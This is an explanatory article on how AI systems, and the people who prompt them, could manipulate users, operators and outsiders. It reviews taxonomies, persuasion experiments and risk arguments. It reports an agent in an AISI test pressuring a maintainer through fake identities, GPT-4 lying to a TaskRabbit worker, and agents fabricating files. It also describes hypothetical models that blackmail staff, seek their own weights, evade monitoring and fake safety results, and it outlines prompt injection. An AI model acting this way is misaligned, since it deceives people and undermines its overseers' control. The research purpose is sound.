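# Manipulation of People by AI Systems and by Those Who Prompt Them

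## Manipulation, persuasion and what makes the harm indirect

An AI system manipulates a person when it influences what they believe or do by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. The harm is often indirect, because the damage comes when the person acts on what the system has led them to believe. Researchers and regulators worry both that people may use AI systems to manipulate others and that the systems may manipulate people without being asked to.

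A simple fraud illustrates the first worry. A fraudster tells a chatbot to write to a widower every evening, ask after his garden, remember his late wife's name and, after a month, bring up an investment. The fraudster chooses the victim and the aim, but the chatbot carries on the conversation that wins the widower's trust.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, came across a case of the second sort. It had set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to.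 Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI as saying that the agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in. The maintainer refused. AISI had asked only for a solution to a test problem, and it called the agent's behaviour unsanctioned.

### The systems and the people around them

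A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model, which turns inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. Chatbots and agents are both AI systems. An agent uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or editing files. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) adds that an agent works with limited or no human oversight and often has memory.

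The operator deploys the system and sets its standing instructions, called the system prompt. The model receives this text before the conversation begins, and the user, the person who talks to the system, usually never sees it. Who holds which role in the same fraud depends on how the fraudster uses the system. If the fraudster copies messages from an ordinary chatbot and sends them to the widower, the fraudster is the user and the widower is an outsider. If the fraudster sets up a chatbot with their own system prompt and lets it talk to the widower directly, the fraudster is the operator and the widower is the user, perhaps without knowing that he is talking to a machine.

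### Kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation, with deception as a special case of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps that division and treats coercion and nudging as related but distinct. An invented case can illustrate the differences, in which a chatbot tries to get a saver to move her money into a certain fund.

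| Form of influence | How it works | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject | Sets out the fund's fees and returns beside those of her present account, with the documents |
| Manipulation without a false claim | Exploits a bias, a fear or an emotional need | Keeps coming back to her dread of becoming a burden on her children |
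| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Tells her that the state guarantees the fund, which it does not |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the person's choices | Threatens to publish her private messages unless she moves the money |
| Nudging | Changes how the choices are laid out | Sends her a form with the fund already ticked |

El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output by three features: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer; it exploits cognitive biases and mental short cuts, or misrepresents information; and it does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because the definition only requires these effects to be likely, an assessor can classify a message without waiting to see whether it affects anyone. The paper also borrows a distinction from bioethics between manipulation that bypasses reason, by working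 outside the person's awareness, and manipulation that counters reason, by stirring up a feeling that the person is aware of and that conflicts with their own judgement.

The categories are less distinct than a table suggests. El-Sayed and colleagues count default options among the mechanisms of persuasion, whereas Akbulut and colleagues would call a pre-ticked box a nudge. The 2024 paper lists threats as a manipulative strategy, although coercion is a separate category in the taxonomy. The role of secrecy is also disputed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them, as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples, such as the guilt trip, whose target may see exactly what is going on and still give way.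 A guilt trip does count as manipulation if the test is what happens to the person's reasoning.

Real conversations mix honest persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames a client about their body. The client signs up for more sessions, and no one can tell whether the evidence or the shaming persuaded them. Experiments have the same problem. Akbulut and colleagues refer to "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because they could measure whether people changed, but the conversations contained both honest and manipulative elements.

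### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can harm its target through both its process and its outcome. Process harm is the damage to the person's autonomy, or to the soundness of their thinking, when someone or something bypasses their reason. Outcome harm occurs if the person ends up worse off as a result. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can cause outcome harm.

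Honest persuasion can still lead to harm. A system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Someone else might follow sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. In both cases the reasons were true, but the person's knowledge was incomplete. The authors sensibly add that an argument in a language or jargon the listener cannot follow does not count as rational persuasion, however good it is, and comes closer to disguised manipulation.

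Manipulation can also occur without causing outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such harm requires the attempt to work and the resulting change to go against the person's interests. The attempt on the open-source maintainer failed because he saw the trick and refused. In other cases the change may do good. Carroll and colleagues mention that a different default on organ-donor forms raises registrations, largely through inertia, and that some would call this beneficial manipulation. Many philosophers answer that manipulation is still a wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh it.

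Akbulut and colleagues go further and hold that attempts at manipulation can harm people whether or not they succeed. This is easier to accept as a rule for testing than as a claim about harm, since a target who sees through the trick may have lost only some time. Developers can observe what a model writes before they release it, whereas outcomes come later and depend on the person. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Experimenters cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, so controlled studies must use small stakes and cannot directly observe the harm the law covers.

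### Harm that passes through a person

Harm is indirect, in the sense that matters for manipulation, when an AI system causes it by changing a person's beliefs or actions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on the reporting of serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, gives an example. A system analyses a medical image wrongly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. The draft treats the system's failure as a cause if the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form without the failure.

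The physician's case involves an error, not manipulation, but as in the fraud, the system causes harm through a human decision. The victim need not be the person whose mind changed. The widower would lose his own savings, while the maintainer's approval would have exposed everyone who ran the software.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when harm depends on a person's decision, because that person might have decided otherwise. The European Commission would limit causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and would exclude harm from users' own unexpected errors. That distinction is hard to apply to manipulation, which works by causing the user's error.

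Writers on AI risk use "indirect" in different ways. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, class manipulation and deception as direct harms because they result from what an AI system outputs or does, though they describe this group of societal harms as "less direct" than harmful content itself. They reserve "indirect harms" for side effects, such as the environmental impact of making and running the hardware. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, write of direct and indirect risks to society, meaning effects that spread and grow through connected social systems. The manipulation of a voter could therefore count as a direct harm in one assessment and an indirect harm in another, even when the facts are not in dispute.

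### Who or what starts it

Hostile prompting means that a person instructs an AI system to manipulate someone, or plants instructions that make it do so. Autonomous subversion means that an AI system manipulates people, or undermines their decisions, without being told to. This distinction resembles the broader one between misuse and misalignment. *Risk Areas* defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against those wishes. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because an operator who builds a manipulative chatbot on purpose may also be its developer, in which case the manipulation isn't against the developer's wishes.

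Prompt injection is a form of hostile prompting, though it can look as if the AI system is acting on its own. An attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a website, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. IBM's *Indirect instructions attack risk for AI* (2025) lists it under that name, where "indirect" describes how the instruction reaches the system rather than how the harm reaches the user. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page directs it to tell her that her bank needs her password. To her, the assistant appears to be deceiving her unprompted, but it is following an instruction that a person wrote.

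Mixed cases are common enough that Gipiškis and colleagues allow for risks that come from humans and AI together, and for intent that is only partial. A company may tell a chatbot to keep customers from cancelling without saying how, and the chatbot may try to make them feel guilty. Assessors dividing the blame in such cases face problems of both evidence and definition.

Whatever the cause, propensity and efficacy need to be measured separately. Propensity is how often a system attempts manipulation under given instructions, and efficacy is how far its attempts change what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues used propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm, and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. They varied the system prompt to see how much the instructions mattered. Under explicit steering, they told the model to use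 particular manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Non-explicit steering is closer to spontaneous behaviour, but a person still supplied the hidden goal, so manipulation under it is not a pure case of autonomous subversion.

### What "intentional" can mean for a model

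Deception is by definition deliberate, which seems to require a mind, but there is a narrower sense of intent that does not. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends to do something if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour bears on some objective. They make no claim about a theory of mind or moral status, and they say that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build. The definition is meant to separate manipulation that happens by chance from manipulation that is part of a systematic pattern.

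One of the tests they review, modelled on criminal law, has four conditions: the system could have acted differently, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it, which for a machine means that the result serves its objective. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recounts an early test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. When asked whether it needed help because it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it was not a robot. This meets three of the conditions, because GPT-4 could have answered differently, it could see whether the worker went on to help, and the help served its task. Foresight is difficult to establish because a language model's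 picture of the world is hard to inspect.

Another approach is to test whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, which doesn't require examining its internal workings. An investigator could rerun AISI's challenge with a project that accepts code without human approval. If the fake identities appeared only when a person had to approve the code, that would be good evidence that they served the goal, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent wanted anything.

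This also helps to distinguish deception from error. A model that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date is not deceiving anyone. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that, when given sabotaged tools or impossible instructions, fabricated local files, among other things. A file fabricated to cover for a failed step is harder to attribute to ignorance, though calling it deception is still an inference from the agent's behaviour.

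In incident analysis, "intentional" has another meaning and usually refers to what people intended. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies misuse, attacks on AI systems and harm by design as intentional, and AI failures as unintentional. If an agent deceived a stranger on its own initiative, the deception would presumably count as an AI failure, and therefore as unintentional, even if the agent had planned it carefully.

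### Reading the measurements

People change their minds for many reasons, so a shift after talking to a chatbot is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot caused it. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to a treatment (here, usually, a conversation with an AI system) or to a control group, which gets something else or nothing. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the treatment. The size of that effect depends on what the control group gets. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read static information cards that favoured one side, so the comparison shows the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading, which may be smaller than its effect relative to no information.

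Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 40% of one group and 50% of another support a policy, the difference is 10 percentage points, although the relative difference is 25%. When people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, researchers report the change in points on that scale.

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and researchers use it to compare studies with different scales. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If people agree more closely to begin with and the standard deviation is 10 points, the same shift is 0.5 standard deviations.

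An odds ratio compares how likely two groups are to do something. The odds are the number who do it divided by the number who do not. Suppose 20 of 100 people in a control group invest in a dubious fund, and 40 of 100 do in a group that talked to a chatbot. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, in the control group and 40/60, or about 0.67, in the chatbot group. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7, even though the share of investors has only doubled. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Odds ratios can also make a small change look large. If 1 in 100 people invested in the control group and 2 in 100 in the chatbot group, the odds ratio would be about 2, though the difference is only one percentage point.

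## The ways an AI system could manipulate users and operators

The findings of an experiment on manipulation depend partly on which techniques the researchers look for. Theorists have classified the possible techniques in several ways, drawing heavily on what psychologists know about how people influence each other. Their lists describe what an AI system could try, but a technique's inclusion is not evidence that it works when a machine uses it.

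### Incentives, persuasion and deception

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical model that an AI company runs internally and that pursues a goal its developers never intended. The paper groups the ways such a model could get employees to help it into incentivisation, persuasion and deception.

Incentivisation changes what the employee stands to gain or lose, so that helping the system becomes rational. In the paper's example of a threat, an employee confides something compromising over many conversations, or the system pieces it together from public sources. The system then blackmails the employee into arguing its case in meetings, widening its access or copying its weights to an outside server. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Bribery is harder to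 picture, because a program has no obvious way to pay. The paper suggests that the system would promise a large reward later, and that a few very ambitious employees might accept.

Persuasion changes the employee's beliefs or values through argument and rhetoric. It can appeal to reasons or exploit social, emotional or cognitive biases. In one of the paper's examples, an employee comes to believe that the system has interests that matter morally, and that the company's safety restrictions violate them. This employee would help the system in good faith. The paper takes no position on whether such a belief could be true, only on its disingenuous use.

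Deception gives a user or operator a false belief, through either a false statement or an omission. For example, a system could report a failed test as a pass. It could also mislead the reader using only true statements, by listing the nine tests that passed and leaving out the one that failed.

This division covers more than manipulation in the narrower sense of bypassing or weakening someone's reasoning. An employee who takes a bribe or is persuaded by a good argument may still be reasoning well. Dassanayake and colleagues include bribery and good arguments because they are concerned with security. They define a manipulation attack by its aim, which is to sway employees towards outcomes that benefit the system and harm the employee or the company. The paper lists 38 techniques in rough order of complexity, from logical argument and simple compliments to lasting structures that keep influencing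 people without further contact. It classes many of them as combinations of categories, such as blackmail with forged evidence, which is both a threat and a deception.

Other researchers focus on whether the aim is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts a stated intent, such as helping or informing, with a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade or keeping the user on the service. It treats whether the influence is good for the user as a separate question. Suppose a shop's assistant gives a customer sound reasons to buy a certain pair of boots, and the shop has secretly told it to favour that brand. This is manipulation under a definition based on hidden aims but a less clear case under one based on reasoning, although a customer who knew about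 the instruction would probably have discounted the advice.

### Mechanisms in conversation

El-Sayed and colleagues ask which features of a model's output make it persuasive and group them into six mechanisms. Several of these mechanisms are harmless or even useful in ordinary conversation.

An AI system can build trust and rapport by being polite, praising users, mirroring their manner and agreeing with them. The psychologist Robert Cialdini has argued that people are more likely to grant a request from someone they like. A chatbot might praise an amateur novelist's chapters for weeks and then recommend an expensive editing service. Rapport can also help the novelist, since she would be more receptive to honest criticism from a chatbot she trusted. El-Sayed and colleagues still see some risk in it, because warmth suggests feelings and bonds that they hold AI systems do not have.

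Anthropomorphism is the tendency to see human traits in something that isn't human. A model encourages it by saying "I", using a human name or simulating emotion, and a voice or a face strengthens the effect. A budgeting assistant called Emma might tell a user that it worried about him all weekend because he hadn't logged in. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found such appeals particularly effective with people looking for social connection.

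Personalisation fits the message to the person. A travel assistant can recommend the train to one user because it is fast and to another because it pollutes less, and neither has any reason to complain. But if a system has learned from earlier chats that a user panics about money, it can also choose the warning most likely to frighten him.

Changing the choice environment means arranging or describing options so that one looks better. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer a sure thing when they think about gains and to gamble when they think about losses. An investment chatbot steering a client towards a risky fund could therefore tell her that her savings are down from last year's peak, even though they are also up since she opened the account. A chatbot can also add an unattractive third option to make one of the other two look better, or leave out facts that count against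 the option it favours.

The fifth mechanism is deception, which includes false claims about identity or expertise, such as a chatbot saying it is a nurse when it gives medical advice. The last mechanism, which El-Sayed and colleagues call manipulative strategies, covers direct pressure such as stirring up fear or guilt, threatening to end the conversation, or gaslighting (making people doubt their own perception of reality).

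The authors rank the mechanisms by how likely each is to damage a person's reasoning. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest, personalisation ranks lowest, and the other three fall in between. The authors admit that the ordering is "not an exact science". Its weakness is that it rates each mechanism separately, even though they acknowledge that the main danger of personalisation is that it makes the others more effective.

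### The eight cues that researchers count

To measure manipulation, researchers need signs of it that they can identify in a transcript. Akbulut and colleagues consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics and chose eight cues, drawn from the 2024 work on mechanisms. In each of the invented examples below, a chatbot presses a mother to buy private health insurance.

| Cue | What the system does | Example |
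|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel that an action, or a failure to act, is wrong or hurts others | Tells her that a caring mother would have signed up already |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one | Tells her that the public hospitals are about to collapse |
| Othering and maligning | Sets "us" against "them", or blames a group unfairly | Blames immigrants for the waiting lists |
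| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines confidence in other people, institutions or the news | Tells her that her doctor is hiding the truth |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermines confidence in her own memory, judgement or abilities | Insists that she agreed to the plan last week, when she did not |
| False promise | Offers a reward that the system cannot secure and that is unlikely to come | Promises that she will never wait for treatment again |
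| Social conformity pressure | Presses the person to follow the norms of a group | Tells her that every other parent at the school has joined |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or a shortage | Tells her that the offer ends tonight, when it has no end date |

The definitions of these cues limit what can be learned from counting how often models produce them. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to spot the cues. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human raters' labels only about 57% of the time on a harder set full of borderline cases. They explain that the cues are partly open to interpretation and have no precise linguistic markers. For example, a warning about hospital waiting times could be an appeal to fear or a fair summary of the news, depending on how long the waits are.

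The list also has no cue for flattery, simulated affection or the omission of contrary evidence, so a chatbot could mislead someone with all three and score zero. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) uses a different list. It shares urgency and guilt with the eight cues but adds feigned innocence, in which the system presents harmful suggestions as well-meant oversights. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different amounts of manipulation because they counted different tactics.

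### Whom a system could target

Users usually ask for advice because they don't know enough to decide alone, so they are poorly placed to notice what the advice leaves out. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which mortgage to take, and it describes three offers but omits a cheaper one. He may check the interest rates he was shown and find them all correct without learning that the cheaper offer exists. Ordinary users also see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether the chatbot is recommending the same lender to everybody.

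Operators and employees are more useful targets for a system that needs permissions, because they can grant them legitimately. An AI customer-service agent might tell its operator that its limits are delaying refunds and ask for direct access to the payment system. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) advise government agencies and others who use AI in high-stakes settings to treat their models as insider risks. An insider already has authorised access to sensitive material and to the staff who handle it. Pistillo and colleagues list blackmail among the ways a model could abuse that access.

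Dassanayake and colleagues describe a slower approach, set in an AI company. A system that assists with safety research earns credibility through useful work, then asks for broader access to speed that work up. If the researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring, it points to its record and to the suffering that delay could cause. Eventually it asks for its own weights, supposedly to look for vulnerabilities in them. Each request sounds like one a good colleague might make, so the pattern is hard to see from any single message. The researchers may also be unable to check the system's reasons because the work is so technical, and competition with other companies gives them a motive to accept those reasons.

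Someone outside the organisation may not know that they are dealing with an AI system. The open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent contacted, for example, had never agreed to use the system and couldn't see its instructions. An agent that writes to strangers can choose its own name and invent supporters. But it starts without the trust that a user or a colleague would give it. A maintainer who gets an unexpected request from people he has never heard of has good reason to be suspicious.

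The fourth possible target is the person who decides whether the system is safe. Developers may support that decision with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. If an AI system helps to write the safety case or run the tests behind it, it can influence the judgement of its own safety. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways a system could do this, including convincingly faking test results and writing a safety report that plausibly omits negative findings.

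AI-generated safety documents can also mislead reviewers without any intent to deceive. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. AI-generated documents can look coherent without anyone having that understanding, and reviewers are under pressure to work fast. The researchers also note that attacking the assurance process could be a way to cause harm. A reviewer given a polished but wrong document would find it difficult to tell whether the system had made a mistake or had deliberately left something out.

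Balesni and colleagues use the term *targeted high-stakes persuasion* for the ability to pick out high-value individuals and persuade them, including by coercion, to take extreme actions that could seriously damage society, national security or global stability. Their examples of such individuals are political leaders, company executives, military officials, people with access to critical infrastructure and personnel who handle weapons of mass destruction. They distinguish this from influencing large numbers of people, such as trying to swing an election or weaken public support for safety requirements. One outcome they would consider unacceptable is a system convincing its developer's leadership to make safety testing much less strict.

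The definition specifies the target and the stakes but not the technique, so a bribe, a lie or a sincere-sounding argument would all count. Average effects on volunteers are a poor measure of this ability. A technique that fails with 999 people in 1,000 is useless for winning an election, but it could be dangerous if the system can identify the one person it works on and that person controls a power grid. Balesni and colleagues include targeted high-stakes persuasion among the capabilities that tests for misuse don't usually cover.

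### One conversation, a long relationship and many conversations at once

In a single conversation, a chatbot's main advantage over a leaflet or an advertisement is that it can adapt to the user's replies. If the mother in the insurance example dismisses a warning about hospitals, the chatbot can try to make her feel guilty in its next message. False urgency suits short conversations especially well because it works by leaving people no time to check what they are told. Dassanayake and colleagues also consider the extreme case of "super-persuasion", a hypothetical ability to convince most people of any view in one conversation. Any contact with a model that had this ability would be dangerous.

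Over a long relationship with an AI system, a user can change in steps too small to notice, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out. The system can remember what the user fears and whom they trust. It can ask for small favours before large ones, repeat an idea until it feels familiar, or become a source of support that the user doesn't want to lose. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how companion apps, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, respond when users try to say goodbye. The app may suggest that the user is leaving too early, hint at something they will miss, or imply that their departure hurts it. These tactics depend on an existing attachment, since few people would stay online to spare the feelings of a program they had just met. They aren't fully covert, because participants rated such farewells as more manipulative than a neutral one.

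Manipulation can also become harder to sustain over time. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening for a month has thirty chances to notice a contradiction and mention it to his daughter. To keep up a false story, the system would have to remember it, and it might try to draw him away from people who could correct it. Doubt in one's environment is therefore a more useful cue in a long relationship than its place in a list of eight might suggest.

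A model that holds many conversations at once could manipulate people in ways that a single conversation doesn't allow. Dassanayake and colleagues describe copies of a model that each nudge a different employee in the same direction until the whole company's attitude to safety has shifted. Copies could also support each other's claims, so an employee who doubts what one copy says and asks another would get what looks like independent confirmation.

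Without human direction, the copies would need to coordinate for this to happen. They might hide messages in ordinary text, or each might arrive at the same plan separately, which the paper judged to be beyond the models of 2025. A hostile operator can avoid this problem by giving every copy the same instructions. A shared bias doesn't require coordination either, because if one copy tends to favour a certain lender, the rest will too. In all these cases, people review very few of the conversations, and a small slant may not be visible in any one of them.

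### Why a system might manipulate without being told to

When a person tells an AI system to manipulate someone, the person supplies the motive. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives an extreme example in which the people who control a very advanced AI use it to manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. Autonomous subversion needs another explanation. The argument that Dassanayake and colleagues give rests on four premises:

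1. Training can leave a system with goals that its developers did not intend. These goals can survive if training never selects against them, or if the system conceals them.
2. Whatever the system's goal, it will usually help to stay in operation and to escape restrictions.
3. People stand in the way, because they can shut the system down, retrain it or refuse it access.
4. People are often easier to get past than technical defences.

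If all four hold, a system with unwanted goals has a reason to manipulate the people around it.

Small-scale examples support the first premise. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to pursue keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The second premise, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies it to agents much more intelligent than people, and argues that they would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the system dislikes anyone. It treats the human ability to override a system as an obstacle to whatever the system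 is pursuing.

The argument only applies to certain kinds of system. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the conditions for a rational attempt at takeover into three groups. The system must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, its motivations must have the right structure, and its overall situation, including its chance of success, must favour the attempt. Manipulating one employee would demand less, but the same kinds of condition apply. Balesni and colleagues add that the system has to recognise that someone with opposing goals has influence over it, and then see the point of playing along, evading that person's control or changing that person's goals. They also expect the most worrying systems to keep the same goals from one interaction to the next. A model whose unwanted goal lasted for only one chat could tell a lie, but it could hardly carry out a campaign over months.

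Philosophers have disputed the inference that agents will pursue something because it is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that are easily confused. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Pursuit can be false even if Goal Realization is true, because agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice one for another. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *The Veto Variable* defends the convergence argument against a related objection but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive is not enough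 to make a prediction without also knowing its size.

The objection is strongest against the claim Thorstad mainly addresses, that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Manipulation can be a much smaller act, and a system whose values rule out a takeover might still mislead a stranger to finish a task. But a small act needs a motive too, and a system that expects its operators to catch a lie and retrain it may serve its own goals better by staying honest.

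Thorstad also doubts that the unwanted goals would be extreme. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fair evidence that language models understand instructions better than the key-collecting agent did, but weaker evidence about what a model would do with real tools and a real obstacle. A system hiding its goals would give the same answer, and Thorstad accepts that a system bent on disempowering people would gain nothing by announcing it.

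Balesni and colleagues offer a way to keep motive and ability apart. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, and break its risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it schemes)

If the three probabilities were, for illustration, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.1, their product would be 0.004, or 4 in 1,000. Raising the first, the probability that the system is able to scheme, to 1 would increase the risk only to 5 in 1,000, whereas doubling the second, the probability that it is inclined to scheme, would increase it to 8 in 1,000. The paper warns that actual estimates would very likely be badly calibrated, so the formula is more useful for sorting evidence than for producing a number. An experiment in which researchers order a model to manipulate volunteers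 can show how well it manipulates, but provides almost no evidence about its inclination to scheme. For hostile prompting, the second probability would instead be the chance that someone gives the order and the model obeys.

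## Experiments on how far AI conversation changes minds

Most experiments on how effectively AI influences people test persuasion in the broad sense. Researchers tell a model to argue for a position, have it talk to volunteers, and measure how far their opinions or choices move. The model may use honest arguments and is often told to rely on facts, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about manipulation. They are still the best evidence available on how much a conversation with an AI system can change people's opinions or choices, and on what makes one system more persuasive than another.

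### Size, training and prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British politics from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model, and then rated the statement again. The 707 statements were balanced between left and right. The researchers told the model which side to argue and assigned it one of eight strategies at random. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

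Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. In the version of their paper published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues report that reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and that talking to the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained among the GPT-4o participants.

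Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. On that trend, using a hundred times the computing power of the then-leading models would add about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but released seven months apart with different further training, differed by 3.5 points. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which are thought to be much larger.

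The researchers then trained models specifically to persuade. Training two open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no detectable difference. It worked better to add a reward model, a second model trained on past conversations to predict how far a reply will move someone. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the open models' effect by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the older GPT-4o. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.6 points. A fraudster or propagandist with a modest budget could therefore come close to the persuasiveness of the leading models of 2025 without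 having to get past those models' safeguards.

Supplying a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, although both techniques are well supported by research on human persuasion.

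Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers', assessed 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The newer version was also about 13 points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive one. The reward model lowered accuracy slightly, while training by imitation raised it by about 5 points but did not increase persuasion.

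The false claims may not have persuaded anyone. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the institute that helped to run the study, suggests that a model pressed for ever more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims persuade by telling one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected any effect from them.

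To estimate what a system built for maximum persuasion could do, the researchers selected the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation they predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations shifted people's views by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. They contained about 22 checkable claims each, and nearly 30% of these were inaccurate.

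### How much personal data helps

Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model personal data about participants made it only slightly more persuasive, although many people have worried that AI would persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. They tested three methods: putting the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it in the prompt, training models on conversations that came with such data, and giving the data to the reward model. The two training methods also used facts such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.4 points on a baseline of 8.5, and no method gained more than a point.

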